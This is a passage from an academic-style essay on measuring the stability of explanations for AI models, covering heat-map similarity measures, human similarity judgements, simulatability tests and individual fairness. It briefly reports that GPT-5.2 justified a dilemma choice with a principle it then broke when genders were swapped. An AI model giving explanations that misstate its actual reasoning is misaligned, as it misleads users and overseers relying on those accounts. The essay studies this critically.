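| Plain gradients | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Part of this increase occurs because a more tolerant measure also gives unrelated maps higher scores. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, 1,000 spread-out pixels and the squares around them cover between a third and nearly all of the picture when w is 3. A map with randomly scattered top pixels would therefore score at least about a third, and possibly close to 1. The scores in the last column mean little unless they are compared with this chance level.

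Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps from before and after a disturbance, and report that 70% of answers agreed with their measure and 30% with top-k overlap. But they counted an answer as agreeing with top-k overlap only if the person preferred the original map. They counted every other answer as agreeing with their own measure, including answers that both maps were relevant to the picture but different from each other. The survey is therefore weak evidence that their measure matches how people judge the maps.

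The tolerance also breaks the triangle inequality. Suppose a series of inputs moves a single highlighted pixel three pixels to the right at each step. With w = 3, neighbouring maps match perfectly, but maps two steps apart don't match at all. An explanation could drift across the whole picture and still pass every comparison between neighbours. This makes the test too lenient, whereas a chain of inputs that people can't tell apart makes it too strict.

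### The same place for different reasons

Tolerance for small shifts doesn't help when two heat maps highlight the same place but the model used something different there. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Good is your Explanation?* that the same pixels can drive two decisions through different visual features. A classifier might recognise one stop sign by its red colour and another by its eight-sided outline. If both heat maps cover the whole sign, every measure of overlap will count the explanations as the same. Conversely, two maps can highlight distant places because the same feature has moved.

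Fel and colleagues respond by comparing explanations only for the same picture, across models trained on different parts of the data. This solves the problem of the moving feature but not the other problem, since one model may still use a sign's colour while another uses its outline.

Fel and colleagues call measuring similarity between explanations an open problem. They checked six candidate distances by moving a bright spot across an image in small steps and by adding increasing amounts of noise. All six distances grew as they should, but neither check involved what the highlighted pixels showed. Fel and colleagues chose 1 minus the absolute value of Spearman's rank correlation. Because of the absolute value, a map whose ranking is exactly reversed, so that the most important pixel becomes the least important, has a distance of zero from the original.

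A recent study of medical images proposes a measure that is meant to capture "high-level semantic differences". Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, call it Convolution Density Agreement and compute it in three steps:

1. Replace each pixel's score with the average over the 3-by-3 square around it.
2. Divide each map by its total, so that its scores add up to 1 like probabilities.
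3. Subtract the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from 1.

Suppose each map highlights a single pixel, which smoothing spreads over a three-by-three square. If the second map's pixel is one place to the right, the two squares share six of their nine pixels and the agreement is 0.67. A shift of two places gives 0.33, and any shift of three or more gives 0. The measure thus gives partial credit for shifts of one or two pixels, which a pixel-by-pixel comparison would not, but it scores a shift of three pixels the same as one of 200. It also uses only the pixels' positions, not whether they show a tumour, a rib or a printed label, so it can't detect the case that Fel and colleagues describe.

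Repetto and colleagues show that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking of explainers. They tested ten attribution methods on skin lesions, chest X-rays and retinal scans, using eight networks, natural corruptions and deliberate attacks. For one vision transformer on skin images with speckle noise, LibraGrad had an agreement score of 0.73 and AttnLRP 0.60, but AttnLRP scored higher on structural similarity, 0.60 to 0.35. The researchers recommend reporting several measures. This reveals the disagreement, but a hospital choosing one explainer still needs to know which differences matter to its doctors.

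### What a person concludes from an explanation

One way to judge whether two explanations are the same is by what people infer from them. On this view, two heat maps are similar if they lead a user to the same belief about the model, however many pixels they share. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, offer a way to compute that belief. They propose that people initially expect an AI system to decide as they would, then compare its heat map with the one they would have drawn themselves to justify each possible answer.

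The comparison uses a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard published in 1987. Someone who has learned something about one thing, such as that a certain berry is edible, may extend it to another. Shepard found that this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with the psychological distance d between the two things, as e^(−λd), where λ sets how fast it falls. Yang and colleagues apply the law to explanations. Let s(c) be the cosine similarity between the AI's heat map and the map people would draw for label c. The distance is then 1 − s(c), and Bayes' rule gives

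odds of label c over label c′ = (odds before seeing the map) × e^(λ[s(c) − s(c′)]).

One of their pictures could be labelled "toaster" or "quill". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user gives "toaster" a probability of 70% before seeing the heat map. The map has a similarity of 0.8 to what people draw for "quill" and 0.3 to what they draw for "toaster". With λ = 5, the odds of "quill" become 0.3/0.7 × e^2.5, or about 5.2 to 1, a probability of 84%. If a slight shift of the map lowers its similarity to the "quill" drawings to 0.79, the probability is still 83%, even if the original and shifted maps share few of their top pixels. A map equally similar to both sets of drawings would leave the probability of "quill" at 30%. The difference between the probabilities that two maps produce could serve as d_E.

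To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs. An image classifier had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given, either without a heat map (41 people) or with one (46). Other participants outlined the regions that mattered for the true label (65 people) or for the alternative (72), and the researchers averaged these outlines to represent the maps people would draw themselves.

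Without heat maps, people expected the classifier to be right in 73% of trials, although it was right on only about a third of the pictures. For the pictures it got wrong, heat maps raised the share of people's guesses about its answer that were correct from 33% to 47%. For the pictures it got right, the maps lowered that share from 86% to about 83%. The theory predicted both changes, with λ as its only adjustable number. Across the 89 pictures, the rank correlation between its predictions and people's actual success was 0.86.

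This figure overstates how much the part of the theory about explanations contributes, because the predictions start from the answers of the group without heat maps. Adding the comparison with people's own drawings reduced the average squared error by 0.014 relative to using those answers alone, a small but statistically reliable gain. Replacing cosine similarity with the sum of pixel differences increased the error by 0.005, though Yang and colleagues also scaled the maps differently for that version.

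There is less evidence for Shepard's exponential curve. It was compared with only one other curve, which did not fall steadily with distance and did worse. This supports the idea that a map counts for less the further it is from a person's own, but other steadily falling curves might fit as well as the exponential.

Used as an explanation distance, the theory would treat small shifts as minor, because people's averaged outlines are broad and smooth. It would not separate the red stop sign from the eight-sided one, since participants outlined where to look and not what to look for. The theory also needs a question whose answer the user doesn't already know. Yang and colleagues asked which label the classifier had chosen, but most stability tests compare inputs with the same label, and a rejected loan applicant already knows the decision. A tester could instead ask what the model would decide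 if part of the input changed, such as the number of missed payments. That would require new data on what people expect, and collecting outlines for just 89 photographs took 137 participants.

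## Whether explanations of a model should follow human similarity

A rejected loan applicant who passes the bank's reasons on to a friend is using the explanation of one case to predict another. The argument for judging stability by human similarity starts from such examples:

1. People use an explanation of one case to predict how the model will treat others.
2. They do this for cases they find similar to the first.
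3. If the explanation doesn't hold for those cases, it misleads them.
4. A stability test should therefore count inputs as similar when people do.

### Testing the premises

The first premise has direct support. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how the language model GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. The volunteers first saw only its answer to an earlier question, and then also its explanation of that answer. When the follow-up concerned something in the explanation, they often quoted the relevant phrase and applied it. Without an explanation, many expected the same answer again. Because Hong and Roth asked for predictions, the study doesn't show how often people make them unprompted.

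The second premise needs a correction, because an explanation can itself supply the respect in which two cases are alike. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that said a monkey would not outlive a human, explaining that monkeys live about 20 years on average and humans about 80. Some annotators thought they could infer from this explanation how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the same comparison of lifespans applies. Others thought they couldn't, because it gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Few people would call the two questions similar before reading the explanation, so similarity ratings from people who haven't read it may miss some of the cases to which readers will extend it. A heat map or a list of word scores states no rule, so its users probably have to rely more on general resemblance.

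*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) gives a clear example of the third premise. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and its explanation was that it should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue.

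Explanations can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In the study with 28 volunteers, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That increase in accuracy is 14 more correct answers out of 700, which may be due to chance.

With the second premise corrected, the premises hold up fairly well. But they only show where a failed explanation does harm, not that the remedy is to make the explanations of similar cases agree.

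### When the model separates cases that people find alike

Most people would consider the two versions of the dilemma alike. A stability test based on human similarity would therefore give GPT-5.2 a good score for citing the same principle in both, even though the model broke that principle in the second. When a model treats two similar cases differently, a faithful explanation has to show the difference, and forcing the explanations to match hides the fault.

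This objection is more serious for some forms of explanation than for others. If gender decided both answers, "spare the women" would explain both faithfully and would be stable. The rule "compare the value with 3" would likewise explain how the earlier decision tree handles both 2.99 and 3.01, while an attribution has to change between them. The conflict is therefore most serious for attributions, which researchers test for stability more often than other explanations.

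Language models make such switches common. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that removing a comma from a prompt can change a model's answer. They conclude that tests of faithfulness shouldn't treat two inputs as similar just because they look similar to people, and should measure the model's sensitivity to wording separately.

### Stability as a sign of real patterns

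An explanation may also be about more than the model. *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) distinguishes four things an explanation can address: how the model behaves near one input, how it works as a whole, how a different input would change the outcome, and how the model captures real patterns in the world. Hancox-Li argues that robustness is desirable to the extent that capturing real patterns matters.

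The argument comes from the philosophy of science, where a result is "robust" if several methods that are at least partly independent reach it. If three fully independent methods each have a 0.2 probability of being unreliable, the probability that all three are unreliable is only 0.008. Robustness in this sense differs from stability across similar inputs, but Hancox-Li connects the two. Measurements have limited precision, so an explanation that changes when inputs vary within the margin of error may reflect the error. And outside chaotic systems, we expect similar phenomena to have similar explanations.

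Models whose predictions agree can still rely on different features. Hancox-Li cites an analysis of data on reoffending that compared many almost equally accurate models. Criminal history was less important in the models where race was more important. An explanation showing that race hardly matters in one model can be faithful to that model and still be poor evidence about the data.

Real patterns matter to a scientist looking for hypotheses and to an engineer planning a better version of the model. They matter less to someone checking whether the current model's calculations work as intended. It is harder to say how much they matter to a rejected loan applicant. Hancox-Li points out that people tend to take an explanation of a refusal as a justification, and expect it to rest on something true of borrowers in general.

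The case for using human similarity is stronger when an explanation is meant to describe the world, provided that people's judgements follow real patterns. Two X-rays that doctors find clinically similar probably have similar causes. But matching explanations are evidence of a real pattern only if they could have differed. An explainer designed to give matching explanations to cases that people find similar would do so whether or not the pattern existed. Hancox-Li's argument therefore supports measuring stability but not imposing it.

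### Separating the explainer from the model

A stability score based on human similarity mixes two sources of instability, which simple algebra can separate. The following is a derivation from the definitions, not an established test. For any two inputs with d_M and d_H above zero,

d_E / d_H = (d_E / d_M) × (d_M / d_H).

The first factor is the explainer's instability relative to the model, which the relative stability scores also measure. The second is the model's instability relative to people. Suppose people find two applicants very similar (d_H = 0.1), but their explanations differ by 0.5. The total ratio is 5, and it can arise in different ways:

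| d_M | Explainer relative to model | Model relative to people | Total | Source of the instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 20 | 5 | Model |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | Explainer |

With a Lipschitz bound of 1, the pair fails the stability requirement in both cases, but the remedies differ. In the first case, someone should examine the model, and smoothing the explanation would hide the problem. In the second, the lender needs a better explainer.

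The tester has to set the units of d_M and d_H before calculating the factors. If the tester recorded d_M in units one twentieth the size, the 0.1 in the second row would become 2, and the tester would blame the model instead of the explainer. One solution is to divide each distance by its median over many random pairs of cases. A second factor of 1 then means that the model separates the two applicants about as much as people do, relative to a typical pair. For d_H, the tester could use the share of loan officers who would decide the two cases differently, which has a meaningful zero, unlike ordinary ratings.

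The equation holds for any positive number in place of d_M, so the split is only as reliable as the model distance. A crude distance, such as the difference in logits, can make a correct explainer look faulty. A large second factor also doesn't prove that the model is wrong, since the model may have detected a faint lesion that doctors overlooked.

### Bounding the explainer by the smoothness of the model

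If the first factor never exceeds A and the second never exceeds B, the total never exceeds A × B. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove a related result, with input distance in place of human dissimilarity. The proof is easiest to follow for explainers that score feature i by removing it and recording the change in the model's output:

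e_i(x) = f(x) − f(x without i).

Suppose the outputs for any two nearby inputs differ by at most L times their distance.

1. The change in the score between x and x′ is [f(x) − f(x′)] − [f(x without i) − f(x′ without i)].
2. The first bracket is at most L · d_X(x, x′). So is the second, because removing the same feature from both inputs can't move them further apart.
3. Each score therefore changes by at most 2L · d_X(x, x′). With n features, the Euclidean distance between the explanations is at most 2√n · L · d_X(x, x′).

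The same limit applies to SHAP, which averages such differences over many subsets of features. The limit is half as large for RISE, which averages the model's output over random subsets that include the feature. The limit for SHAP is about 2.8L with the lender's two columns. For a digit with 784 pixels, it is 56L, which permits very large changes.

Khan and colleagues also allow for models that are smooth for most pairs of nearby inputs but not all. They define an explainer's astuteness as the probability that the explanations of two nearby inputs from the data differ by no more than a chosen multiple of the distance between the inputs. If most nearby pairs satisfy the smoothness condition, most should have similar explanations too. For SHAP, the guaranteed share can be lower because the proof also involves inputs with features removed. For RISE, they prove the result only for models that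 always satisfy the condition.

They trained the same four-layer network with a strong, weak or no limit on L, and the strong limit gave the most astute explanations. They also compared observed astuteness with the predicted minimum for seven datasets, four kinds of classifier and three explainers. Observed astuteness exceeded the minimum in all 84 combinations, by an average of 0.003 to 0.761 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem therefore held, but its minimum was often too low to be informative. "Nearby" was also defined broadly, since the radius was the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as nearby.

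Part of the improvement from smoother models may be due to scale. Multiplying a model's output by 0.1 divides L and every SHAP score by ten. This brings the explanations closer together, so they count as more astute, although the ranking of the features stays the same.

Replacing d_X with human dissimilarity would break the second step of the proof. In Tversky's contrast model, shared features make things more similar, so removing a shared feature from both applicants makes them less alike. The theorem still supports looking for the cause of instability in the model, because a rough model can make even a sound explainer unstable. The explainer can also cause instability. Khan and colleagues mention that LIME can sort the values in a table into bins, so two almost identical applicants on either side of a bin's edge can get completely different explanations, however smooth the model is.

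### What a good explanation does in each case

Whether people find two cases alike and whether the model treats them alike are separate questions, which gives four combinations.

| | The model treats them alike | The model treats them differently |
|---|---|---|
| People find them alike | The explanations agree | The explanations reveal what made the difference |
| People find them different | The explanations agree and show that the visible difference had no effect | The explanations differ where the model's reasons differ |

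When people and the model both treat two cases alike but the explanations differ, this usually suggests a fault in the explainer. An exception can arise with attributions that offer recourse, meaning that they point towards a change that would get the user a better result. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that for some continuous models, no attribution can offer recourse to everyone for whom such a change exists and also vary continuously with the input.

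Suppose the score is x², and users want to raise it by 0.5 but can change x by at most 1. Users below −0.25 must lower x, users above 0.25 must raise it, and users in between can do either. A continuous attribution that is negative on the left and positive on the right has to pass through zero somewhere in between, where it would give no direction to a user who could move either way. A useful attribution therefore has to jump, and two nearly identical users on either side of the jump will get opposite advice. The decomposition would attribute this instability to the explainer, although the problem is that the explainer is allowed to give only one answer. Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting all the directions that work, so that both users would learn that they can move either way.

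When people find two cases alike but the model doesn't, it is harmful for the explanations of those cases to agree. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. It then denied that it is hard to find pork belly there. The first explanation would have been better if it had revealed why the model answered the two questions differently. Testers need human judgments of similarity to find such pairs, because people will wrongly extend the explanation of one case to the other. The content of the two explanations should then depend on the model.

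The guarantor and the borrower from the earlier loan example show the opposite case. If a lender's model ignores word order, it may treat the two applicants alike, and faithful explanations should then match. It would be useful for a loan officer to learn that the model ignored who owed the money. An ordinary stability test limits how much explanations may differ but never requires them to differ, so it can't detect an explainer that hides this.

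People and a model may both distinguish two cases, but for different reasons. A doctor may see pneumonia in one of two X-rays while the model responds to a change of scanner. The explanations should then differ about the scanner, even if the doctor expected them to differ about the lungs. Stability requirements don't help here, so the tester has to check faithfulness directly.

### Asking people to predict the model

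Counterfactual simulatability tests the first premise's prediction directly, by measuring whether people can infer from an explanation how the model will answer related inputs. An explanation that revealed GPT-5.2's preference about gender would do well, because readers could predict the switch. The test doesn't require explanations to agree, and it doesn't need a way to measure the distance between them.

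Chen and colleagues introduced this test for explanations in free text, with two scores:

- Precision is the share of related inputs for which people's inference matches the model's answer, leaving out inputs where the explanation doesn't allow an inference.
- Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between the related inputs to which the explanation applies.

On general-knowledge questions, precision was between 77% and 84% for explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It fell to 38% when Chen and colleagues made the model justify the answer it had not chosen, so precision can detect bad explanations. Precision had almost no correlation (0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation, so training models to give explanations that people like may not make the models easier to predict.

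*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to longer answers. It measured how much of the content people expected after reading an explanation appeared in the model's next answer. For news summaries, 81% to 89% of that content appeared, compared with only 51% to 59% for medical advice. The medical result is less certain, because the language model that split explanations into separate points did so correctly only 57% of the time.

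These precision scores don't show how well people would have predicted the model without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement as a share of the largest possible one:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

A rise from 80% to 86%, for example, is a gain of 30%. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from tables of medical, financial and employment data, and found gains of 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. Some of the predictors may have been wrong even without the explanations.

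Much of the gain may come from general information about the task. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, average gains were still 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The predictors were also language models, not people. In the study with 28 volunteers, a language model acting as judge matched people's yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time.

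A later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), put attributions through a similar test. A language model predicted how three other models would answer a second question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the predicting model's accuracy.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
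| The most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Word scores, which many stability tests compare, hardly helped. A stable list of words can therefore be of little use for predicting the model, at least for questions like these.

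Researchers still use similarity when they choose the related inputs. Hong and Roth constructed the volunteers' follow-up questions in seven ways, and accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82% depending on the method. Chen and colleagues had a language model write the related questions. Their generality score also needs a similarity measure, and they tried cosine similarity and two measures of word overlap. Limpijankit and colleagues note that slight differences in symptoms can call for completely different medical advice, so an explanation of the advice to one patient applies to fewer other cases than an explanation of a summary.

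For most of their datasets, Mayne and colleagues grouped numbers into bands, then chose cases that differed in at most two columns of a table. By this count, the applicant with a missed payment and the one with an extra £1,000 are equally close to applicant x, unless the two incomes fall in the same band and so don't count as different. In a separate test, the gain from explanations shrank as the researchers allowed more columns to differ. Chen and colleagues hold that a model's users and developers should decide which related cases matter to them.

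## Which people's similarity, and who decides

A model's users may disagree with its developers, or with other groups of users, about which cases are related. Psychologists have measured such disagreements by having people with different training sort the same things.

### Physics problems and trees

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, gave 24 mechanics problems from a textbook to eight advanced physics doctoral students (the experts) and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics (the novices). Everyone was asked to group the problems by how they would be solved, without using pencil and paper. Experts made 8.4 groups on average and novices 8.6, and both came close to reproducing their groups when they sorted the problems again.

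Novices and experts grouped the problems very differently. All eight novices paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts paired two problems that look unrelated but can both be solved using conservation of energy. The two groups shared only five of the 20 categories that more than one expert or more than one novice used.

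Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems that varied the objects and the physical laws separately, including two that were identical except for the question at the end. One novice sorted entirely by objects and cover stories, and put two problems under conservation of energy because they mentioned energy, although solving them requires conservation of momentum. A professor's sorting differed from the intended laws on one problem, and a graduate student's differed on four. A fourth-year undergraduate sorted by law but subdivided the groups by object.

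These are single cases, and the main experiment had only 16 participants. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave three introductory classes a similar task that included some of the original problems, and reported findings that contrast with those of Chi and colleagues. The split between novices and experts may be less sharp than the 1981 study suggests. Even so, that study shows that stating the purpose of a comparison doesn't guarantee agreement, because people also need the knowledge to apply it.

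Experts can also differ among themselves. In a study by Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran (1997), 24 tree experts from the Chicago area sorted cards naming 48 kinds of tree. *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) reports that the experts grouped the trees that "go together by nature", merged their groups into larger ones, and then split the original groups into smaller ones. The distance between two trees was the number of links between them in the resulting hierarchy.

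The taxonomists' distances correlated 0.97 with scientific classification, and they made no groups based on use. Landscapers made the most groups of that kind, such as street trees and shade trees. Park maintenance workers often set aside "weed trees", which grow where nobody wants them, drop branches and need a lot of upkeep. Although the experts' work affected some of their similarity judgements, most groups overall followed botanical kinds, and a statistical test found a consensus among the experts.

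The differences were larger when experts had to extend a fact from some trees to others, which is closer to what people do with an explanation. Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, told experts about two new diseases, one found in two dissimilar trees (a pine and a willow) and the other in two similar ones (both birches), and asked which disease would probably affect more other kinds of tree. Over several such questions, taxonomists chose the dissimilar pair 86% of the time, landscapers 71% and maintenance workers 27%. Many maintenance workers reasoned that birches are susceptible and widely planted, so a disease of birches has more chances to spread. Similarity ratings don't capture this sensible argument, so a tester who wants to know how far people will extend an explanation should also ask them directly.

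An expert may not pick the most central record in a cluster as the standard for comparison, although this is a common way of choosing reference cases. When Lynch and colleagues asked the same experts to rate how good an example of a tree each species was, height and weediness predicted the ratings better than average similarity to the other trees did.

### Individual fairness and its metric

Research on fair decisions faced the same question about fifteen years ago. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly, a principle now called individual fairness. The classifier M gives each person a probability for each outcome, and for any two people x and y it must satisfy

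D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d is the dissimilarity of the two people for the task, and D is the difference between their probabilities. For example, if two applicants have a dissimilarity of 0.1 and approval probabilities of 70% and 55%, the difference of 0.15 exceeds 0.1 and breaks the rule. The rule is the stability requirement applied to decisions instead of explanations, with L set to 1.

Dwork and colleagues are openly sceptical of the company that makes the decisions, so they don't let it choose the similarity metric d. They expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be public and open to continual revision. Ideally it would reflect the truth about who is similar, and otherwise the best approximation that society can agree on. The company can still choose any classifier that satisfies the metric. Dwork and colleagues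 admit that justifying access to such a metric is one of the most challenging parts of their proposal, but point out that lenders already use one implicitly when they rely on credit scores.

People affected by a decision can use a public metric to support a complaint. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence. With a public metric, two applicants could also produce such evidence of a failure in a bank's explanations by comparing the letters it sent them.

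### Getting the metric from people

Nobody can rate the similarity of every pair of people, so researchers collect a limited set of judgments. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) has a panel of experts score a small sample of pairs. A sample can't guarantee fairness for every other pair, so the paper proves a weaker guarantee. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) fits a metric to answers about triplets, such as whether one person is more similar to a second or to a third.

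Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, worked on a classifier that flags toxic online comments. They rewrote comments to mention a different demographic group, using word lists, a style-transfer network and the language model GPT-3. Nine crowd workers then judged each of 720 pairs. Workers answered that treating the two comments differently would be unfair 83% to 86% of the time, depending on the rewriting method. A majority gave this answer for 94% to 98% of the pairs. The majority figures make the agreement look stronger than it was, since workers gave a different answer about one time in six.

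Disagreement was much greater on hard pairs. To train a similarity measure, Dorner and colleagues collected a single judgement on each of 5,490 pairs. They then asked two more people about each of 500 pairs that one worker had judged similar but for which the measure's predictions were especially uncertain. For 47% of these pairs, the majority of the three judgements contradicted the first.

The learned measure reached a balanced accuracy of 66.7%, where guessing gives 50%. At that setting it identified only 47% of the pairs that people thought did not deserve equal treatment. Its plain accuracy was 78.3%, slightly below the 78.8% that a measure would get by calling every pair similar. Using it to filter the training pairs brought no clear improvement. A toxicity classifier trained on all the pairs treated 96.5% of human-approved pairs alike, compared with 97.4% after filtering and 82.1%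 without any such training. The learned model of human judgement therefore added little to the benefit of generating the pairs.

Dorner and colleagues warn against using their labels directly in high-stakes applications, because the workers were mostly American and were neither experts in discrimination law nor the people most affected. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) studies how raters' demographics affect their judgements of individual fairness and the classifiers trained on those judgements.

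People's decisions don't reveal a clear similarity metric either. *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback* (2022) reanalysed the answers of 400 crowd workers who had predicted from short descriptions whether defendants would reoffend. It grouped similar descriptions into clusters and checked whether each worker gave the same answer throughout a cluster. Most workers did so in 80% to 90% of the clusters, but none did in all of them. Some of the exceptions may be due to carelessness, and others may be due to differences that the worker noticed but the clustering ignored. The data don't show which are which.

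### Fleisher's objections

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) raises four objections to treating individual fairness as the definition of fairness. Some apply to explanations more than others do.

The first objection is that similar treatment is not enough. A system that rejects every university applicant treats similar people similarly, and so does one that raises everybody's risk score for no reason. Fleisher rejects the reply a defender could give, that such systems are unjust but not unfair, partly because a rejected applicant who called the treatment unfair would seem to be right. The objection applies in full to explanations, since an explainer that gives everyone the same false reason is perfectly stable. The defender's distinction between unjust and unfair doesn't help there, because the reason would still be false.

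Fleisher's second objection is that the people who supply the metric may be biased. Averaging many judgements removes random errors but leaves any bias that the judges share. If every loan officer overstates the dissimilarity of two groups of borrowers by 0.3, the average of a thousand officers' ratings will too. A stability test based on their ratings would then tolerate different explanations for borrowers with the same finances. Fleisher recommends pairing individual fairness with statistical checks on groups. A lender could do the same for explanations by comparing how often the test fails within each group and between groups.

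The third objection is that a metric already contains a moral judgement. Fleisher compares two universities. One favours white applicants because racism makes them more likely to succeed later, and the other adds points to black applicants' test scores to correct for unequal opportunities. Each can satisfy the formula under some metric, and the formula can't show which metric is fair. Dwork and colleagues accept that society has to settle the metric, and Fleisher accepts that the method remains useful once society has done so.

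Only part of this objection applies to explanations. A tester can study the factual question of which cases people will extend an explanation to, and doesn't have to settle the moral question of which differences *ought* to affect a loan. But the tester still makes a moral choice when deciding whose mistakes matter most.

Finally, Fleisher argues that some values have no common scale. A person torn between two careers may still be torn after one employer offers £100 more. If the careers had been tied, the extra money should have settled the choice. If similarity for some task depends on such values, no single number can express it. This affects any explanation measure that combines several respects, but a requirement stated for one respect at a time avoids most of the problem because it doesn't trade one respect against another.

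### One refusal seen by four people

Suppose the lender refuses applicant y, who earns £30,000, has missed one payment and wants to borrow £10,000. Four people have a use for the explanation:

- The developer wants to find faults in the model or the explainer.
- The loan officer wants to check whether the refusal makes sense as lending.
- The applicant wants to know what to change and whether friends face the same obstacle.
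- The regulator wants to find out whether the lender treats some groups worse.

The applicant's use differs from the others because it extends over time. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) points out that other inputs or the model itself may change before an applicant can act on advice. If the bank tells someone to earn £10,000 more, the comparison that matters most to them is between their file today and their file when they reapply. The survey also describes work in which researchers trained a model to give two nearly identical people very different advice, with one having to do much more. This gives the regulator a reason for concern, because a lender could use the same method to set harder conditions for one group.

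The table gives invented but plausible dissimilarities between y's file and four others. The first is y's file with the income entered as £30,010. The second belongs to applicant x, a friend with the same job, income and loan request but no missed payment. The third belongs to a shop owner who has missed one payment, earns £90,000 and wants to borrow £30,000, which is the same share of income as y's loan. The fourth belongs to a colleague who has the same finances as y but took a two-year break from work to look after children.

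| Compared with y | Developer | Loan officer | Applicant | Regulator | Average | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income entered as £30,010 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Friend without a missed payment | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Shop owner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Colleague with a career break | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The developer judges similarity by the distance between the columns. The officer, like the physicists, judges it by what governs repayment rather than by surface features. Setting aside the trivial change in income, the officer finds the shop owner most similar to y. The applicant judges similarity by job and pay. The regulator considers the career break a likely proxy for sex and wants the lender to ignore it. All four agree only about the pair that differs by £10, which is the kind of pair a test with a very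 small radius covers. Such a test avoids the dispute over whose similarity to use, but it doesn't show whether the explanation holds for the friend.

### Ways of combining the judgements

The simplest rule is to agree on one measure, such as the average. This gives a single score, and the lender can publish the measure in advance, as Dwork and colleagues want. But the average can be far from the judgment of the person with the most at stake. The regulator puts the colleague at 0.1 from y, while the average allows the explanations to differ three times as much as the regulator's measure would.

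A stricter rule is to satisfy everyone. If rater k assigns the dissimilarity d_k, the explanations must meet

d_E(e(x), e(y)) ≤ L · d_k(x, y) for every rater k.

The tightest of these limits decides, so the rule is the same as

d_E(e(x), e(y)) ≤ L · (the smallest d_k(x, y) that anyone assigned).

Adding a rater can lower the smallest value but never raise it. If one careless person enters 0 for x and y, the two explanations must be identical, whatever everyone else entered. The explainer then cannot give the missed payment more weight for y than for x, although the payment is the only difference between them. With 50 raters who each enter a mistaken zero for 2% of pairs, about 64% of pairs would have at least one mistaken zero.

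Dorner and colleagues mention, as an alternative to majority vote, a yes-or-no version of this rule that requires equal treatment whenever at least one participant believes it necessary. If only 20% of people consider a pair alike, the chance that at least one of nine raters does is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. The rule would therefore count most such pairs as alike, even though 80% of people consider them different.

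Taking the median within each audience and then the smallest of those medians protects against a careless individual, but the smallest values can still link cases that nobody finds alike. In the table, the applicant puts the friend at 0.1 from y, and the officer puts the shop owner at 0.1 from y. By the triangle inequality, the explanations for the friend and the shop owner can then differ by at most 0.2L, even if all four people consider those two cases completely different.

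The strictest rule makes more sense for decisions than for explanations, because a lender that must explain two decisions alike can comply by hiding a real difference in how the model reached them. If the lender must instead treat two people alike, it can comply by changing the model.

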